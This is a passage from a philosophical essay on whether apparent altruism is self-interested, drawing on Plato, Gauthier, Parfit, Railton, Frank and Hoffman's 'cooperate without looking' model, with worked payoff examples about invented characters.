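Suppose getting the purse back is worth 20 points to its owner. With a θ of 0.7, Nora counts the owner's gain as 0.3 × 20, or 6, and will return the purse if the trip costs her less than about 8.6 points. If a bus strike raises the cost to 10 points, which she counts as 7, she stays at home. She would still have walked if the purse had been worth 30 points to the owner, since she would have counted that gain as 9. An observer who saw only her refusal might miss this and conclude that she had been after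 something all along. A larger loss to the owner makes no difference to Martin unless it brings him a larger reward. So when someone refuses to help at a high cost, it helps to ask whether she would have agreed if the other person had needed it more.

Even this question will miss some altruists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a man who never does anything unless it is best for himself, so he never knowingly accepts a loss for anyone else, however great the need. Yet he may still do some things partly because they are good for other people, and those acts can be altruistic in a weak sense. To find out whether he has this motive, we have to look at cases where he loses nothing by helping. A man who is too ill to use his theatre ticket might ring the box office so that someone else can have the seat. If he would do this with no prospect of thanks, he has some motive besides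 his own advantage, even if he would not have paid a bus fare to do it.

Some of the rewards that have to be removed are ones nobody else can see. If Ruth would feel guilty about keeping the purse, returning it benefits her even after the owner withdraws the reward. A stricter test is therefore whether she would return it if she also expected to feel nothing afterwards. Even if she would, that shows only that she had some motive other than the removed rewards. She may be following a principle, like Ines, or acting from habit.

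### The ring of Gyges

The most famous version of this test is in Plato's *The Republic*. Socrates says justice is among the goods people should want both for their own sake and for their results. Glaucon, Plato's brother, replies that most people class it with exercise and medicine, which they would choose only for their results. He doesn't claim to believe this, but he makes the case as strongly as he can because he wants to hear Socrates refute it.

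A shepherd called Gyges finds a gold ring on a corpse and discovers that he can become invisible by turning its setting towards his palm. He uses the ring to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the kingdom. Glaucon asks his listeners to imagine two such rings, one for a just man and one for an unjust man. He says both men would take what they liked from the market and kill or free whom they pleased, which would mean that people are just only because they have to be.

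The ring removes the penalties for injustice and also puts many new things within reach. Suppose Nora could take a coat worth 10 points to her from a rich merchant who would lose 15 points by it. She weighs her gain at 7 and his loss at 4.5, so she takes it, as Martin would. She would not take the same coat from a beggar who would lose 30 points, because she weighs that loss at 9, but Martin would. Glaucon is right that the just and the unjust might both steal if they were invisible, but to conclude that the just man had cared about nobody, he would have to show that they would steal the same things from the same people.

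The ring is a fairer test when the act is helping, because it changes only whether anyone will ever thank or blame the wearer. If a woman drops her purse, an invisible Martin has no reason to pick it up for her, while an invisible Ruth can still put it back in her bag with almost no effort.

Glaucon then proposes a harsher test. If a just man seems to be just, people will honour him, and nobody can tell whether he cares about justice itself or only about the honours. So the just man must have the worst possible reputation until he dies, and the unjust man the best. Those who praise injustice say that such a just man would end up scourged, racked, blinded and impaled. A man who stayed just through all that would plainly not be doing it for the honours. But one who gave in on the rack might still have cared a good deal about justice, because the test adds terrible suffering as well as taking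 away the rewards.

Plato's other brother, Adeimantus, points to rewards that the ring does not remove. Parents and poets also promise just people good harvests and an everlasting banquet after death, and invisibility does not hide anyone from a god. A strategic agent's behavior depends on what it believes it will gain. Gyges tested the ring several times before he relied on it, and a cautious man who had only just found it would go on behaving well for a while. Hume's sensible knave would likewise hand in a purse every time if he suspected that somebody had planted it to test him, and an observer would learn only that the knave thought he might be caught.

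### More than one motive

Many people who help want the other person to do well and also want something for themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who slows down near playing children because she doesn't want to hurt them and doesn't want to be punished for reckless driving.

Removing the reward can give a misleading answer about someone like Clare. Suppose she has found a purse, and returning it will take an afternoon that is worth 10 points to her. The owner's relief is worth 6 points to her and the reward another 6, for a total of 12, so she goes. Without the reward she would stay at home, but she would also stay at home if she didn't care about the owner. The test makes her look like Martin, although she would not have gone without an ultimate desire for someone else's good.

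If each motive were worth 12 points instead, Clare would go for either one alone. The test then shows that her concern would have been enough, but not whether it played any part in her going. Perhaps she thought only about the money, and would have thought about the owner if there had been no money. Interpreters of Kant disagree about similar cases. According to *Kant on duty in the groundwork*, Richard Henson holds that an action has moral worth when the motive of duty would have been sufficient by itself. Barbara Herman thinks duty has to be the primary motive. Noa Latham objects that it makes no sense for someone to have several motives for an action and be moved by only one.

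Henson's condition is easier to check because it depends only on what would have happened without the other motive. But Herman seems right that a motive can be strong enough to move someone without actually moving her. Meeting either condition is enough to show that Clare cares about the owner at all. If her concern would have sent her out on its own, she has an ultimate desire for the owner's good, whatever she was thinking about that day.

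Conversely, a person may act from concern today even if she wouldn't have in slightly different circumstances. In *Moral Worth and Doing the Right Thing by Accident*, Isserow (2018) discusses Julia Markovits's example of a dog-lover who risks her life to save a group of strangers, but who would have saved her dog instead if it had also been in danger. Few people would withhold praise from her for that reason. Isserow agrees with Paulina Sliwa that what an agent would have done in other circumstances doesn't settle whether she deserves praise for what she did. Such facts are relevant to judging her character.

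Not everyone separates the two so sharply. Isserow reports that Nomy Arpaly gives more credit for a right action to someone whose moral concern would persist in hard times. Arpaly and Isserow are discussing praise, but the distinction also applies to motives. The dog-lover may have gone into danger entirely for the strangers' sake, even if she would have lost that desire on seeing the dog. Whether she has a standing concern for strangers is a question about many situations, most of which will never arise. What she would do in them is much better evidence of whether she has that concern than of her motive for a single rescue.

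### Self-interest on standby

Most people don't calculate anything when a friend asks for help moving a sofa. In *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, Pettit (2000) sees a problem here for economists who explain social life by self-interest, because people mostly seem to think about friendship, fair play and what others expect of them. He suggests that self-interest is usually absent from people's thinking but ready to affect it. He finds the alternative, that people are selfish without knowing it, about as implausible as classical Freudianism.

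On Pettit's account, a person follows habit and the ordinary demands of friendship or politeness until a decision is likely to leave her much worse off. Alarm bells then ring, and she starts to consider her own advantage. The alarm might go off because the situation is unusual, because something like it has hurt her before, or because she notices that people in her position are doing better than she is. Once she considers her own interests, she will usually act on them, though he allows that some people sacrifice themselves anyway. How much it takes to set off the alarm varies from person to person.

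Pettit compares self-interest to a row of posts on either side of a rolling ball. As long as nothing pushes the ball, it rolls straight without touching them. The posts don't make the ball roll, but they explain why it would stay on its path if something pushed it. Similarly, self-interest may explain why a habit of helping survives disturbances, even if it has never caused anyone to help.

Suppose Pettit's account is true of Dora, who always helps her friends move house. She would stop if helping became very burdensome, but her reason for helping may still be that her friend needs a hand. Helping is easy enough for her to do it, but it doesn't follow that she helps because it is easy. Similarly, a man who would leave a cinema if it caught fire isn't watching the film because the building is not on fire.

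But the lack of calculation doesn't show that she cares. Pettit quotes the philosopher David Lewis, who says an action can be rational even when the agent does it from habit, because conscious reasoning would override the habit if it stopped serving his desires. Martin no longer works out the value of Olga's eggs every Friday. He has filled the crate out of habit for ten years, but he would stop soon after he noticed that the eggs had stopped coming. His help depends on a return. Dora would still carry the boxes to the van if her friend were emigrating and could never do anything for her again, because her help depends only on the burden staying below a certain level.

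Pettit thinks that few people would ignore the alarm when it rang. He admits that this is an empirical question, but he supports his answer with the common wisdom of two thousand years of political thought, including the lesson that nobody can be trusted with the ring of Gyges. This evidence is weak because most of that tradition was about rulers, who face larger temptations than people carrying sofas. *The Virtual Reality of the Invisible Hand* also doubts that self-interest in reserve can reconcile the economist's picture of the mind with the ordinary one, though it accepts that the idea clarifies what economists are doing when they explain social patterns by self-interest.

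Pettit's model also leaves room for people who are neither calculating nor concerned, such as someone who returns a telephone call although she knows she has nothing useful to tell the caller. She would do it with no prospect of reward, so she passes the test that Martin fails. But she would also do it if the call did the other person no good, because she is only being polite. To find out whether Dora is also only being polite, one would have to see whether she still turned up to carry boxes after her friend had hired a removal firm and no longer needed help.

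## Can a selfish agent have reason to stop calculating?

Martin fills Olga's crate out of habit, but he would stop if her eggs stopped coming. Suppose she is about to emigrate and they have time for one last exchange. Each will leave a crate on the other's doorstep at the same hour, and nobody else will ever hear what was in it. Martin would like to promise her good apples, but he would have no reason to keep the promise. Olga knows him well enough to see that, so they both send rubbish. To get the eggs, Martin would have had to be someone who keeps a promise even when he gains nothing by keeping it, and Olga would have had to know this about him.

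The philosopher David Gauthier uses this point to answer Hobbes's Foole. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximizer always takes the option she expects to best satisfy her own preferences. A constrained maximizer cooperates with people who are likely to cooperate with her, even when defecting would benefit her more, as long as the arrangement is roughly fair and she expects to do better than if everyone acted separately. She behaves like a straightforward maximizer with anyone else.

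Martin sent good apples for ten years to protect his future trade, which doesn't make him a constrained maximizer. MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, quotes Gauthier's warning that constrained maximization "is not straightforward maximization in its most effective disguise". If Martin were a constrained maximizer, he would also send good apples on the last day, provided he expected good eggs in return.

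### Gauthier's argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A disposition is rational if someone who has it can expect to satisfy her preferences at least as well as she would with any other disposition.
2. If people can judge one another's dispositions well enough, a constrained maximizer does better than a straightforward one.
3. If a disposition to choose is rational, so are the choices that express it.
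4. Among people who can judge her well enough, it is therefore rational for her to cooperate with a cooperator even when she would gain more by defecting.

Gauthier wants these premises to hold for someone who cares about nobody else, so he can't appeal to sympathy.

The second premise depends on some arithmetic. Suppose that cheating a cooperator is worth 1, mutual cooperation 2/3, mutual cheating 1/3, and cooperating with a cheat 0. If everyone's disposition were in plain view, nobody would cooperate with a straightforward maximizer, so she would get 1/3 every time. A constrained maximizer would also get 1/3 from straightforward maximizers, but 2/3 from people like herself. The straightforward maximizer would do better if other people were equally willing to cooperate with both, since she would get 1 from a cooperator when the constrained maximizer got only 2/3, and both would get 1/3 from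 a cheat.

Gauthier thinks real people are translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty. *Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained* (2021) sets out his calculation for this case in general form. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximizers in the population, *p* the chance that two of them recognise each other when they meet, and *q* the chance that a straightforward maximizer exploits a constrained one.

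Everyone starts from the 1/3 that mutual cheating brings. A constrained maximizer gains another 1/3 whenever she and someone like her recognise each other, and loses 1/3 whenever somebody exploits her. A straightforward maximizer gains 2/3 whenever he exploits someone. On average they get:

- constrained maximizer: 1/3 + *rp*/3 − (1 − *r*)*q*/3
- straightforward maximizer: 1/3 + 2*rq*/3

The first total is larger when *rp* is greater than (1 + *r*)*q*. Dividing both sides by *rq* gives

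*p*/*q* > 1 + 1/*r*.

If half the population is constrained, constrained maximization does better only when *p* is more than three times *q*. When *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, the constrained maximizer averages about 0.43 and the straightforward one 0.40. If *q* rises to 0.3, the straightforward maximizer does slightly better, averaging about 0.43 against 0.42. When only one person in ten is constrained, *p* must be more than eleven times *q*. Even if nearly everyone is constrained, *p* must be more than twice *q*.

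These figures leave out the mistake in which one constrained maximizer trusts another but gets nothing because the other fails to trust her. *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen 1994) adds this possibility. With the payoffs used here, it can raise the constrained maximizers' average, since one gets 1 and the other gets 0, which averages 1/2 rather than 1/3.

Franssen's more serious objection is that the argument may work only for a single agent joining a population that follows fixed rules. Gauthier's formula treats *r* as given, but if the neighbours are also choosing their dispositions, *r* depends on what they choose. In a village of straightforward maximizers, the first person to become constrained has nobody to cooperate with and may get exploited. Nobody gains by becoming straightforward if almost everyone is constrained and *p* is well over twice *q*. Selfish people could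 therefore remain straightforward even though they would all be better off if they were almost all constrained.

Gauthier compares only two of the possible dispositions. Suppose Martin cooperates with constrained maximizers but cheats anyone who would cooperate with him whatever he does. He gets as much from constrained maximizers as Gauthier's agent does, and more from unconditional cooperators. If there are enough unconditional cooperators, self-interest favours this less attractive disposition, unless his treatment of them makes everyone else unwilling to cooperate with him.

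### Can it be rational to make oneself irrational?

Critics have disputed the third premise most. Darwall (1986), in *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, calls it the Inheritance Principle, because a choice is supposed to inherit its rationality from the disposition behind it. Parfit (2001) explains that the usual self-interest theory counts an act as rational if it can be expected to be best for the agent. On Gauthier's version, people should aim to benefit themselves only with their dispositions.

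Parfit thinks that a person can have good reason to make himself irrational, and that his acts are still irrational afterwards. Darwall discusses one of Parfit's examples, from the economist Thomas Schelling. A man is about to face someone who will use threats to get something valuable from him. Threats work only on people who can respond to them sensibly, so he has good reason to take a drug that makes him behave at random for a short time.

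Gauthier can accept this, because his premise covers only dispositions to choose according to some principle, and the drugged man isn't following one. He also limits the premise to fully rational agents, which excludes people with faulty judgement. Someone prone to wishful thinking may do well to follow a rule that discounts her hopes, but the rational choice for her is still the one a clear-headed person would make.

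Threats are a harder case for Gauthier. Suppose Martin becomes someone who always carries out his threats, so that his neighbours will give way to him. He threatens to flood the lane unless Olga gives him free eggs, though the flood would ruin his own cellar as well as her henhouse. She refuses. If becoming such a man offered Martin the best prospects, the third premise implies that it is rational for him to flood the lane, even though he would ruin his cellar and gain nothing. Gauthier at first accepted conclusions of this kind, even about nuclear retaliation. This implication counts heavily against the premise. The usual self-interest theory says, more believably, that Martin should leave the lane alone.

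Gauthier later changed his view. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994) he asked whether someone who carries out a plan can expect to do better than if she had never adopted it. Martin gets 2/3 if he keeps his agreement with Olga, compared with 1/3 without an agreement, so keeping it is rational. Carrying out his failed threat is not, because it leaves him worse off than if he had never made it. In *Twenty-Five On* (2013) Gauthier moved further from maximization, and argued that rational people who can cooperate should aim together for an outcome that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off. This standard makes cooperation easier to defend, but the Foole can reject it, since he only asked what was best for himself.

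Parfit also objects to using self-interest to argue for constraint. If the usual theory is true, constrained acts that leave the agent worse off are irrational. If it is false, its advice to become constrained is no evidence that constraint is rational. Dean (1997), in *A Defence Of Constrained Maximization*, replies that the usual theory and constrained maximization agree about many choices, including those where the agent's decision doesn't affect how others behave. Choosing a policy can be such a choice, so someone may consistently use ordinary maximization to choose a policy of constraint. Dean accepts that this answers only the dilemma, and that Gauthier still has to explain why a theory of rational action should be faulted if people do worse by following it.

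MacIntosh considers a case in which one person acts first. Suppose Olga has already delivered the eggs because she could see that Martin was constrained. Martin's disposition has now got him the eggs, so by the standard that led him to adopt it, he should drop it and keep his apples. Dean thinks it perverse to say that the best policy for a situation becomes the wrong one merely because the situation has arisen. He adds that Martin can cheat a partner only if she has misjudged him, whereas straightforward maximizers do badly even when they judge each other perfectly.

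Dean is right that Martin would have had no eggs if Olga had foreseen a change of heart. But Martin has the eggs now, and if he still wants only what is best for himself, it's hard to see why that should matter to him. Darwall finds the same difficulty in Gauthier's theory as a whole. If a disposition is rational because it gets the agent what she wants, it is natural to judge her acts by the same standard.

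### Pretending to be constrained

Martin might do even better if he only seemed constrained. Sayre-McCord (1989) takes up this problem in *Deception and Reasons to Be Moral*. A reader of the online essay *Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints* asks why people who judge acts only by their results wouldn't just pretend to follow strict rules. The reply is that other people can see through the pretence, partly because people discuss their moral views openly.

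Gauthier's formula allows for some deception through *q*, which measures how often it works, but it gives everyone the same *q* even though some people are much better liars than others. Suppose half the population is constrained, *p* is 0.9, and the average cheat would exploit a constrained Martin one time in ten. If Martin becomes constrained, he can expect about 0.47. He can expect the same if he stays straightforward and fools constrained maximizers four times in ten, so if he can fool them more often than that, he does better by staying straightforward. As Darwall notes, the case for constraint may fail for particular people, depending on how well they can deceive others, how much doing so burdens them and what situations they are likely to face.

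Constrained maximizers can respond by learning to judge people better, but that takes effort, and cheats can practise deceiving them. According to MacIntosh, Gauthier himself seems to accept that a purely economic man with the ring of Gyges would have no reason to treat others fairly.

### Can Martin choose his dispositions?

Even if Martin would be better off constrained, he can't constrain himself just by deciding to. He can promise himself to send good apples, but on the last day he will still want the extra money. According to MacIntosh, the philosopher Edward McClennen proposed that rational agents should resolve to cooperate and then keep to the resolution. MacIntosh objects that someone whose preferences haven't changed still has no reason to keep to it.

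MacIntosh sees two ways to interpret Gauthier's disposition. The first is that it is a mechanism, such as a compulsion induced by hypnosis or a very strong habit, that makes Martin cooperate whatever he prefers at the time. It must be permanent, because Martin would otherwise switch it off once he had the eggs. But cooperation forced in this way isn't voluntary, and MacIntosh would say that Martin has rationally arranged to behave irrationally.

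On the second interpretation, Martin acquires a new preference for cooperating with people who share that preference. With Gauthier's payoffs, cheating a cooperator gains him 1/3, so the preference has to be worth more than 1/3 to him. He will then send good apples because he most wants to, and he will have no wish to escape the disposition afterwards. The preference also protects him from exploitation, since he cooperates only with people who share it. MacIntosh thinks this is the better interpretation, though it means Martin isn't really constraining himself.

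Most people who have such a preference acquired it from their upbringing, or perhaps partly from natural selection, rather than by choice. Gauthier expects societies to train people to feel guilty when they cheat, and the economist Robert Frank argues that emotions like guilt can make a commitment believable. An adult who wants to change can try to do so gradually, by choosing different company or by keeping small promises until breaking them feels unpleasant. He can't be sure that this will work, or that he will change only as much as he wants to.

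Darwall points out that a preference for cooperating may not be enough to reassure other people. Suppose Martin has come to enjoy honest dealing but is ultimately guided by whatever will make his life as a whole go best. If Olga knows this, she will expect him to cheat whenever the gain is larger than the pleasure of honesty. He can win her trust only if his new preference can outweigh his interests.

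### Does the constrained maximizer care about anyone?

On the last day, a constrained maximizer sends good apples even though she knows that rubbish would serve her other ends better, so she isn't a strategic helper in the sense used so far. But she may still have no ultimate desire for Olga's welfare.

Suppose the eggs have arrived, and Martin learns that Olga is leaving an hour early and will never open his crate. If he wanted her to have apples for her own sake, he would see no point in filling it. If he wanted to keep his side of bargains for its own sake, he might fill it anyway, as Ines would. If he were acting compulsively, he might fill it without wanting to.

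MacIntosh mentions the welfare of others as one thing Martin might come to prefer for its own sake. But Gauthier's argument gives Martin little reason to choose unconditional concern, because selfish partners could exploit it. A preference for cooperating with cooperators brings the same benefits without that risk.

Gauthier's argument also leaves out people who can't offer anything in return for help. A constrained maximizer has no bargain to keep with a confused old woman without relatives, for example. Martin will help her if he also cares about her, but the argument gives him no reason to start caring.

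### The paradox of hedonism

Friendship may give a selfish person a better reason to care about someone. After Olga leaves, Martin is lonely. He notices that people with friends seem happier, so he starts visiting George, a retired bus driver who likes chess. On the way home each Tuesday, he works out how much he enjoyed the visit, which is usually not much. George talks mostly about his daughter's new job. This is dull to anyone who doesn't care how she is getting on, and George can tell that Martin isn't listening.

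Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), calls this the paradox of hedonism, meaning that people who are too intent on pleasure get less of it. Some pleasures come only to people who want something other than pleasure. Martin would enjoy hearing that the daughter had done well if he already hoped she would. Keeping track of his enjoyment also gets in the way, because he can't follow the story while wondering whether he likes it.

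The paradox doesn't apply to every pleasure, since a man can run a hot bath purely for enjoyment and still enjoy it. The paradox is also a weaker claim than Butler's argument that pleasure always presupposes a desire for something else. But if it is true of friendship, and friendship matters a great deal to happiness, then a selfish person has a strong reason to become less selfish. Darwall makes a similar point in discussing moral theories. The value of love and friendship may depend partly on the motives of the people involved, so someone who is always trying to produce the most value may be unable to have them.

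In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit uses cases like this to show how a theory can be indirectly self-defeating. A person who tries to achieve the aims it gives her may achieve them less well, even if she never makes a mistake about which act is best. He describes Kate, a writer whose strongest desire is for her books to be as good as possible. She works until she is exhausted and depressed. She would be happier if she worked less hard, but she would work less hard only if she cared less about her books, and then she would find her work boring. The desire is good for her overall, though acting on it is sometimes bad for her.

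A theory is self-effacing if, by its own standard, people should believe some other theory instead. Martin believes that he has reason to do only what is best for himself. If he would be happier believing that George's welfare matters in its own right, by his present standard he should try to believe it. Parfit doesn't think that being self-effacing proves the self-interest theory false. A painter might be happier believing that his pictures were good, but the belief wouldn't make them good.

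### Railton's sophisticated agent

Martin may not need to forget his original aim. In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984), Peter Railton describes a sophisticated hedonist, who wants the happiest life he can have but doesn't decide what to do each day by asking what will make him happy. He lets himself become absorbed in people and projects for their own sake. But he would change his way of life if he came to think a different one would be happier.

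Railton is mainly interested in a moral version of this agent, who aims at the best results for everyone. He imagines a husband called Juan, who looks after his wife because he loves her but would try to live differently if he thought his way of life was morally indefensible. Chappell argues that this psychology doesn't answer the complaint that consequentialism, the view that only results matter in the end, has the wrong picture of a good person's character. But an agent can have a motive whether or not it is the right one, so Juan may still really love his wife.

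Suppose Martin becomes a sophisticated hedonist and grows fond of George after a year of Tuesdays with him. One night George is frightened about an operation, and Martin takes two buses in the rain to sit with him. Martin wants George to feel less afraid, and we can now distinguish how that desire arose, what sustains it, and what it is a desire for.

Martin first tried to become fond of George because he hoped to be happier. His fondness now survives through habit and shared jokes, and because he hasn't found that it makes him miserable. But he wants George to be less afraid. If George's daughter reached the hospital first and calmed him down, Martin would have what he wanted, even if he was still on the bus.

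The three questions can have different answers for the same person. A man may begin helping his neighbour out of pity, with an ultimate desire for her good, and continue only because she has put him in her will.

The hardest case is one where self-interest seems to sustain the desire. If Martin became convinced that his friendship with George was ruining his life, he would try to stop caring about George, but he would not stop right away. He would have to do something about it, perhaps by moving away or not answering the phone, and he would worry about George while he did. His desire to return a purse, by contrast, disappears as soon as the reward does. This difference suggests that his concern for George is not just a means to happiness, though his willingness to give it up can make it look like one.

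He might also decide against it. As long as he cares about George, he has a reason to stay the sort of person who visits him, because George would suffer without the visits. Whether he acts on that reason depends on how much he cares by then. Someone who becomes fond of other people to be happy therefore risks becoming unwilling to stop caring about them when it no longer makes him happy.

### Concern first adopted for gain

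Under Kitcher's fourth condition, Martin isn't acting as an altruist if he wants to help George because he expects it to serve his solitary desires, such as his wish to be happy. If the condition covers everything that led up to the bus ride, Martin fails it, because he would never have become fond of George if he hadn't hoped to gain. If it covers only what he expects from the action now, he passes, because he isn't going to the hospital for his own benefit.

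The second reading is better. The first would mean that Martin could never become an altruist, however devoted he was to George, even if he had forgotten how the friendship began and would give George a kidney. It would also distinguish him from someone who feels the same about George and would make the same sacrifices, but who happened to meet George at a funeral. Piccinini and Schulz might still call Martin's altruism non-classical if rewards helped to produce it. But that describes where his desire came from, and he can still have an ultimate desire for George's good.

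But the second reading still excludes some agents. Suppose Martin stops on the hospital steps, asks himself whether going in will make him happier, and loses all interest when the answer is no. He fails the fourth condition, so he isn't a sophisticated hedonist with a concern for George. Even if he had been thinking only about George on the bus, his desire to help still depended on what he expected to get.

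Between these two cases, it matters how often a person reviews his concern for others and how quickly he can give it up. If Martin could drop his concern instantly, and did so whenever a better offer came along, his partners would be no safer than they were with the old Martin. MacIntosh's objection about the eggs would also apply to friendship, since George might be kind to Martin for years and then find him gone on the day George needed help. A concern that takes months to wear off is more reliable because Martin can't discard it during a single temptation, though he may still act against it if the temptation is large enough.

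Suppose George then has a severe stroke and no longer knows who Martin is. Martin first wanted a friend only because he was lonely, and the visits no longer make him happy. But if he now cares about George for George's sake, he still has a reason to go.

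## Why should others care about the motive if the help is the same?

Before his stroke, George had a practical reason to wonder why Martin came every Tuesday. Knowing why would have helped George predict whether the visits would continue if he fell ill, though Martin's motive made no difference to the visits he had already had.

### Emotions that keep promises

Robert Frank, in *Passions Within Reason* (1988), argues that emotions can benefit people by making them act against their interests at the time. In one example, Smith wants to steal Jones's $200 briefcase. Jones would lose $300 in earnings by spending a day in court to get it back. Smith can safely take the briefcase if he knows that Jones thinks only about money. But if he knows that Jones would be too angry to let the theft go, Smith leaves the briefcase alone, and Jones keeps it without having to go to court.

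Guilt can do the same for a promise. Suppose cheating Olga in their last exchange would gain Martin 2 points but make him feel guilt as bad as losing 3. He then does better by keeping his word, and if Olga knows about his conscience, she can safely send the eggs. They each get 3 points instead of 1. Sympathy can help too, since Martin gains less by cheating Olga if the thought of her disappointment would make him suffer.

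Gauthier's argument also needed dispositions that other people could partly see, but Frank's doesn't require anyone to choose a disposition. Frank thinks emotions are convincing because people have so little control over them. Few people can blush on purpose, and a liar may blush without wanting to.

An egoist might point out that if Martin keeps his word only to avoid guilt, he is still looking after himself. Olga has little reason to mind. A penalty that depends on the neighbours would deter him only while they were watching, but he would feel guilty even if nobody saw him break his promise. If she only wants to predict what he will do, she needs to know whether he will still have his reason for keeping the promise on the last day, and that reason can be selfish.

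### Can people tell who will defect?

Olga can rely on Martin's conscience only if she can tell that he has one. Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested this ability in 1993 with 99 strangers. They talked in groups of three for half an hour, knowing that each would then play a single prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two. They could promise to cooperate, but the promises were not binding. Two cooperators got 2 dollars each, two defectors got 1 dollar each, and a lone defector got 3 dollars while the partner got nothing. Everyone also predicted what the other two would do.

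Only about a quarter of the choices were defections. When players predicted a defection, they were right a little over half the time, so the people they suspected defected about twice as often as average. But their predictions overall were barely more accurate than if they had predicted cooperation every time.

Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, ran three similar experiments and combined the results with those of the original and two other studies. Players predicted who would cooperate better than chance in two of the new experiments, but not in the third, which included groups of four. Across all six studies, the odds that a player would predict cooperation were 2.19 times as high for partners who then cooperated as for those who defected. If players trusted 80 of every 100 cooperators, they would also trust about 65 of every 100 defectors, with a margin of error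 from 53 to 75. People seem to have some ability to spot defectors, but they would still trust most of them.

The players may also have spotted nervous liars without learning anything about their general character, because they all knew that the game was coming. In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013) asked 105 students to talk in threes for ten minutes and told them about the game only afterwards. About two-thirds of the choices were to cooperate, but the players could not predict which ones. Another group watched the conversations on video without knowing that a game would follow. Their predictions were more accurate, but reliable only for people of the opposite sex. Manson and colleagues also failed to confirm an earlier finding that four gestures, including crossing the arms and touching the face, give defectors away.

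This is a problem for Frank, because people often choose their friends and business partners long before any particular temptation arises. But ten minutes is short compared with the ten years Olga has watched Martin, and someone who expects no deal has no reason to show that he keeps his promises.

A signal is also useful only if cheats find it hard to copy. *Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma* reports that game-show contestants who started the laughter were more likely to cooperate. But cheats can presumably laugh as easily as anyone else, so if laughing regularly won people's trust, cheats would have good reason to do it too.

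Even someone who could predict cooperation perfectly would not know which players cared about their partners. Some may have kept their word on principle, while others may have worried about running into their partner the next day. Sparks and colleagues observe that students at the same university may doubt that any meeting is their last, whatever the experimenter promises.

### Refusing to look at the price

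Olga may learn more from how Martin decides. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) gives the example of asking colleagues to proofread a paper. One agrees at once, and another asks how long it is. Both may end up reading it, but people are more suspicious of the second, who might have refused if the paper had been longer.

Hoffman and colleagues build a game around this difference, in which only one of the two players can defect. Suppose Martin still owes Olga a crate of apples every Friday, but a dealer now telephones each week with an offer for the same crate. Olga can hear through the wall whether Martin answers. Each week has four steps:

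1. Chance decides whether the dealer's offer is low or high.
2. Martin either answers the phone and hears the offer, or lets it ring.
3. He gives Olga the good apples, or sells them and leaves her rubbish. He can sell without having heard the price.
4. Olga knows whether he answered and what he left her. She either ends the arrangement or carries on, and if she carries on, there is another round with probability *w*.

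Suppose an honest week is worth 1 point to each of them and *w* is 0.8. The dealer's offer is worth 2 points to Martin in four weeks out of five and 10 points in the other. When he sells to the dealer, Olga loses 6 points because she has promised the apples to her customers.

For Martin, carrying on honestly is worth 1/(1 − 0.8), or 5 points. If he hears an offer of 2, he turns it down because taking it would end the arrangement, but if he hears an offer of 10, he takes it. With a partner like this, Olga gains 1 point four times out of five and loses 6 the other time. She loses an average of 0.4 points a week, so she would be better off with no partner.

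Now suppose she ends the arrangement whenever he answers the phone. Once he answers, he has already lost the arrangement, so he sells at either price. That brings him 3.6 points on average (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10), compared with 5 for letting it ring. So he doesn't answer, and Olga gets good apples even in the weeks when the dealer would have paid 10.

In general, let *a* be the value of an honest week to Martin, *L* and *H* the low and high offers, and *p* the chance of the low one. If Olga ends the arrangement whenever he looks, cooperating without looking is at least as good for him as any alternative when

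*a*/(1 − *w*) ≥ *pL* + (1 − *p*)*H*.

If she lets him look and ends the arrangement only when he cheats, he will cooperate every week only when

*a*/(1 − *w*) ≥ *H*.

The first condition depends on the average temptation and the second on the largest one. With Martin's figures, the first holds if the high offer is worth at most 17 points, and the second holds only if it is worth at most 5. If the high offer were worth 4, Olga could let Martin answer the phone, because he would turn the dealer down anyway. If it were worth 20, he would do better to sell the apples without asking the price.

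Answering the phone does Olga no harm in itself, but she has a reason to end a good arrangement over it. If she reacted only to rubbish, Martin would answer every call, turn down the low offers and take the first high one. This plan is worth about 7.8 points to him and leaves her about 1.1 points worse off. Hoffman and colleagues show that if there is even a small chance that he will look, she does better by paying attention to whether he does.

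Trust can still fail to develop. If Olga always ends the arrangement after one week, Martin has no reason to send good apples, and if he never sends them, she has no reason to continue. They don't need to do the arithmetic to reach either outcome. In simulations where players gradually adopt whatever has worked well, some populations settle on cooperating without looking and others on never cooperating.

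Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game*, apply the idea to a single meeting. Someone who hasn't looked at the payoffs can only go by their average, so if cooperating is better for him on average, his partner can safely let him choose whether to cooperate.

This all depends on Olga hearing the phone. If Martin kept a second one in the shed, he could get his 7.8 points without her knowing until the rubbish arrived. Hoffman and colleagues assume that people can't look secretly. They think this is more realistic than the assumption Frank needs, that someone in love today has no option to defect tomorrow. People do give themselves away by hesitating or asking how many pages there are, but Martin can also work out what a friendship is worth to him on a bus without anyone noticing.

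Hoffman and colleagues conclude that authentic altruism is possible, because people who think only about the benefits to others win enough trust to make up for the risks. But their model shows only that its first player, who wants points just for himself, does well by ignoring what he would give up by helping. People can ignore this without caring about Olga. Ines does so when she returns a purse on principle, and a man who had never thought of selling the apples would do equally well.

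The model also suggests when such a partner will leave. Hoffman and colleagues expect love to survive a single temptation but to fade after a permanent change in a person's alternatives, such as one brought by sudden success. If the dealer began to offer 10 points most weeks, Martin would no longer gain by leaving the phone alone. Someone who cared about Olga might also sell the apples, but would at least think about what she would tell her customers.

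### Do people trust helpers who ignore the cost?

Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, tested the idea in two experiments with money. Participants decided whether to cooperate at their own expense. In one experiment, they could choose whether to find out exactly how much cooperating would cost them. In the other, Jordan and colleagues measured how long they spent considering the cost. Some participants knew that observers would see how they reached their decision, while for others the process stayed hidden from observers.

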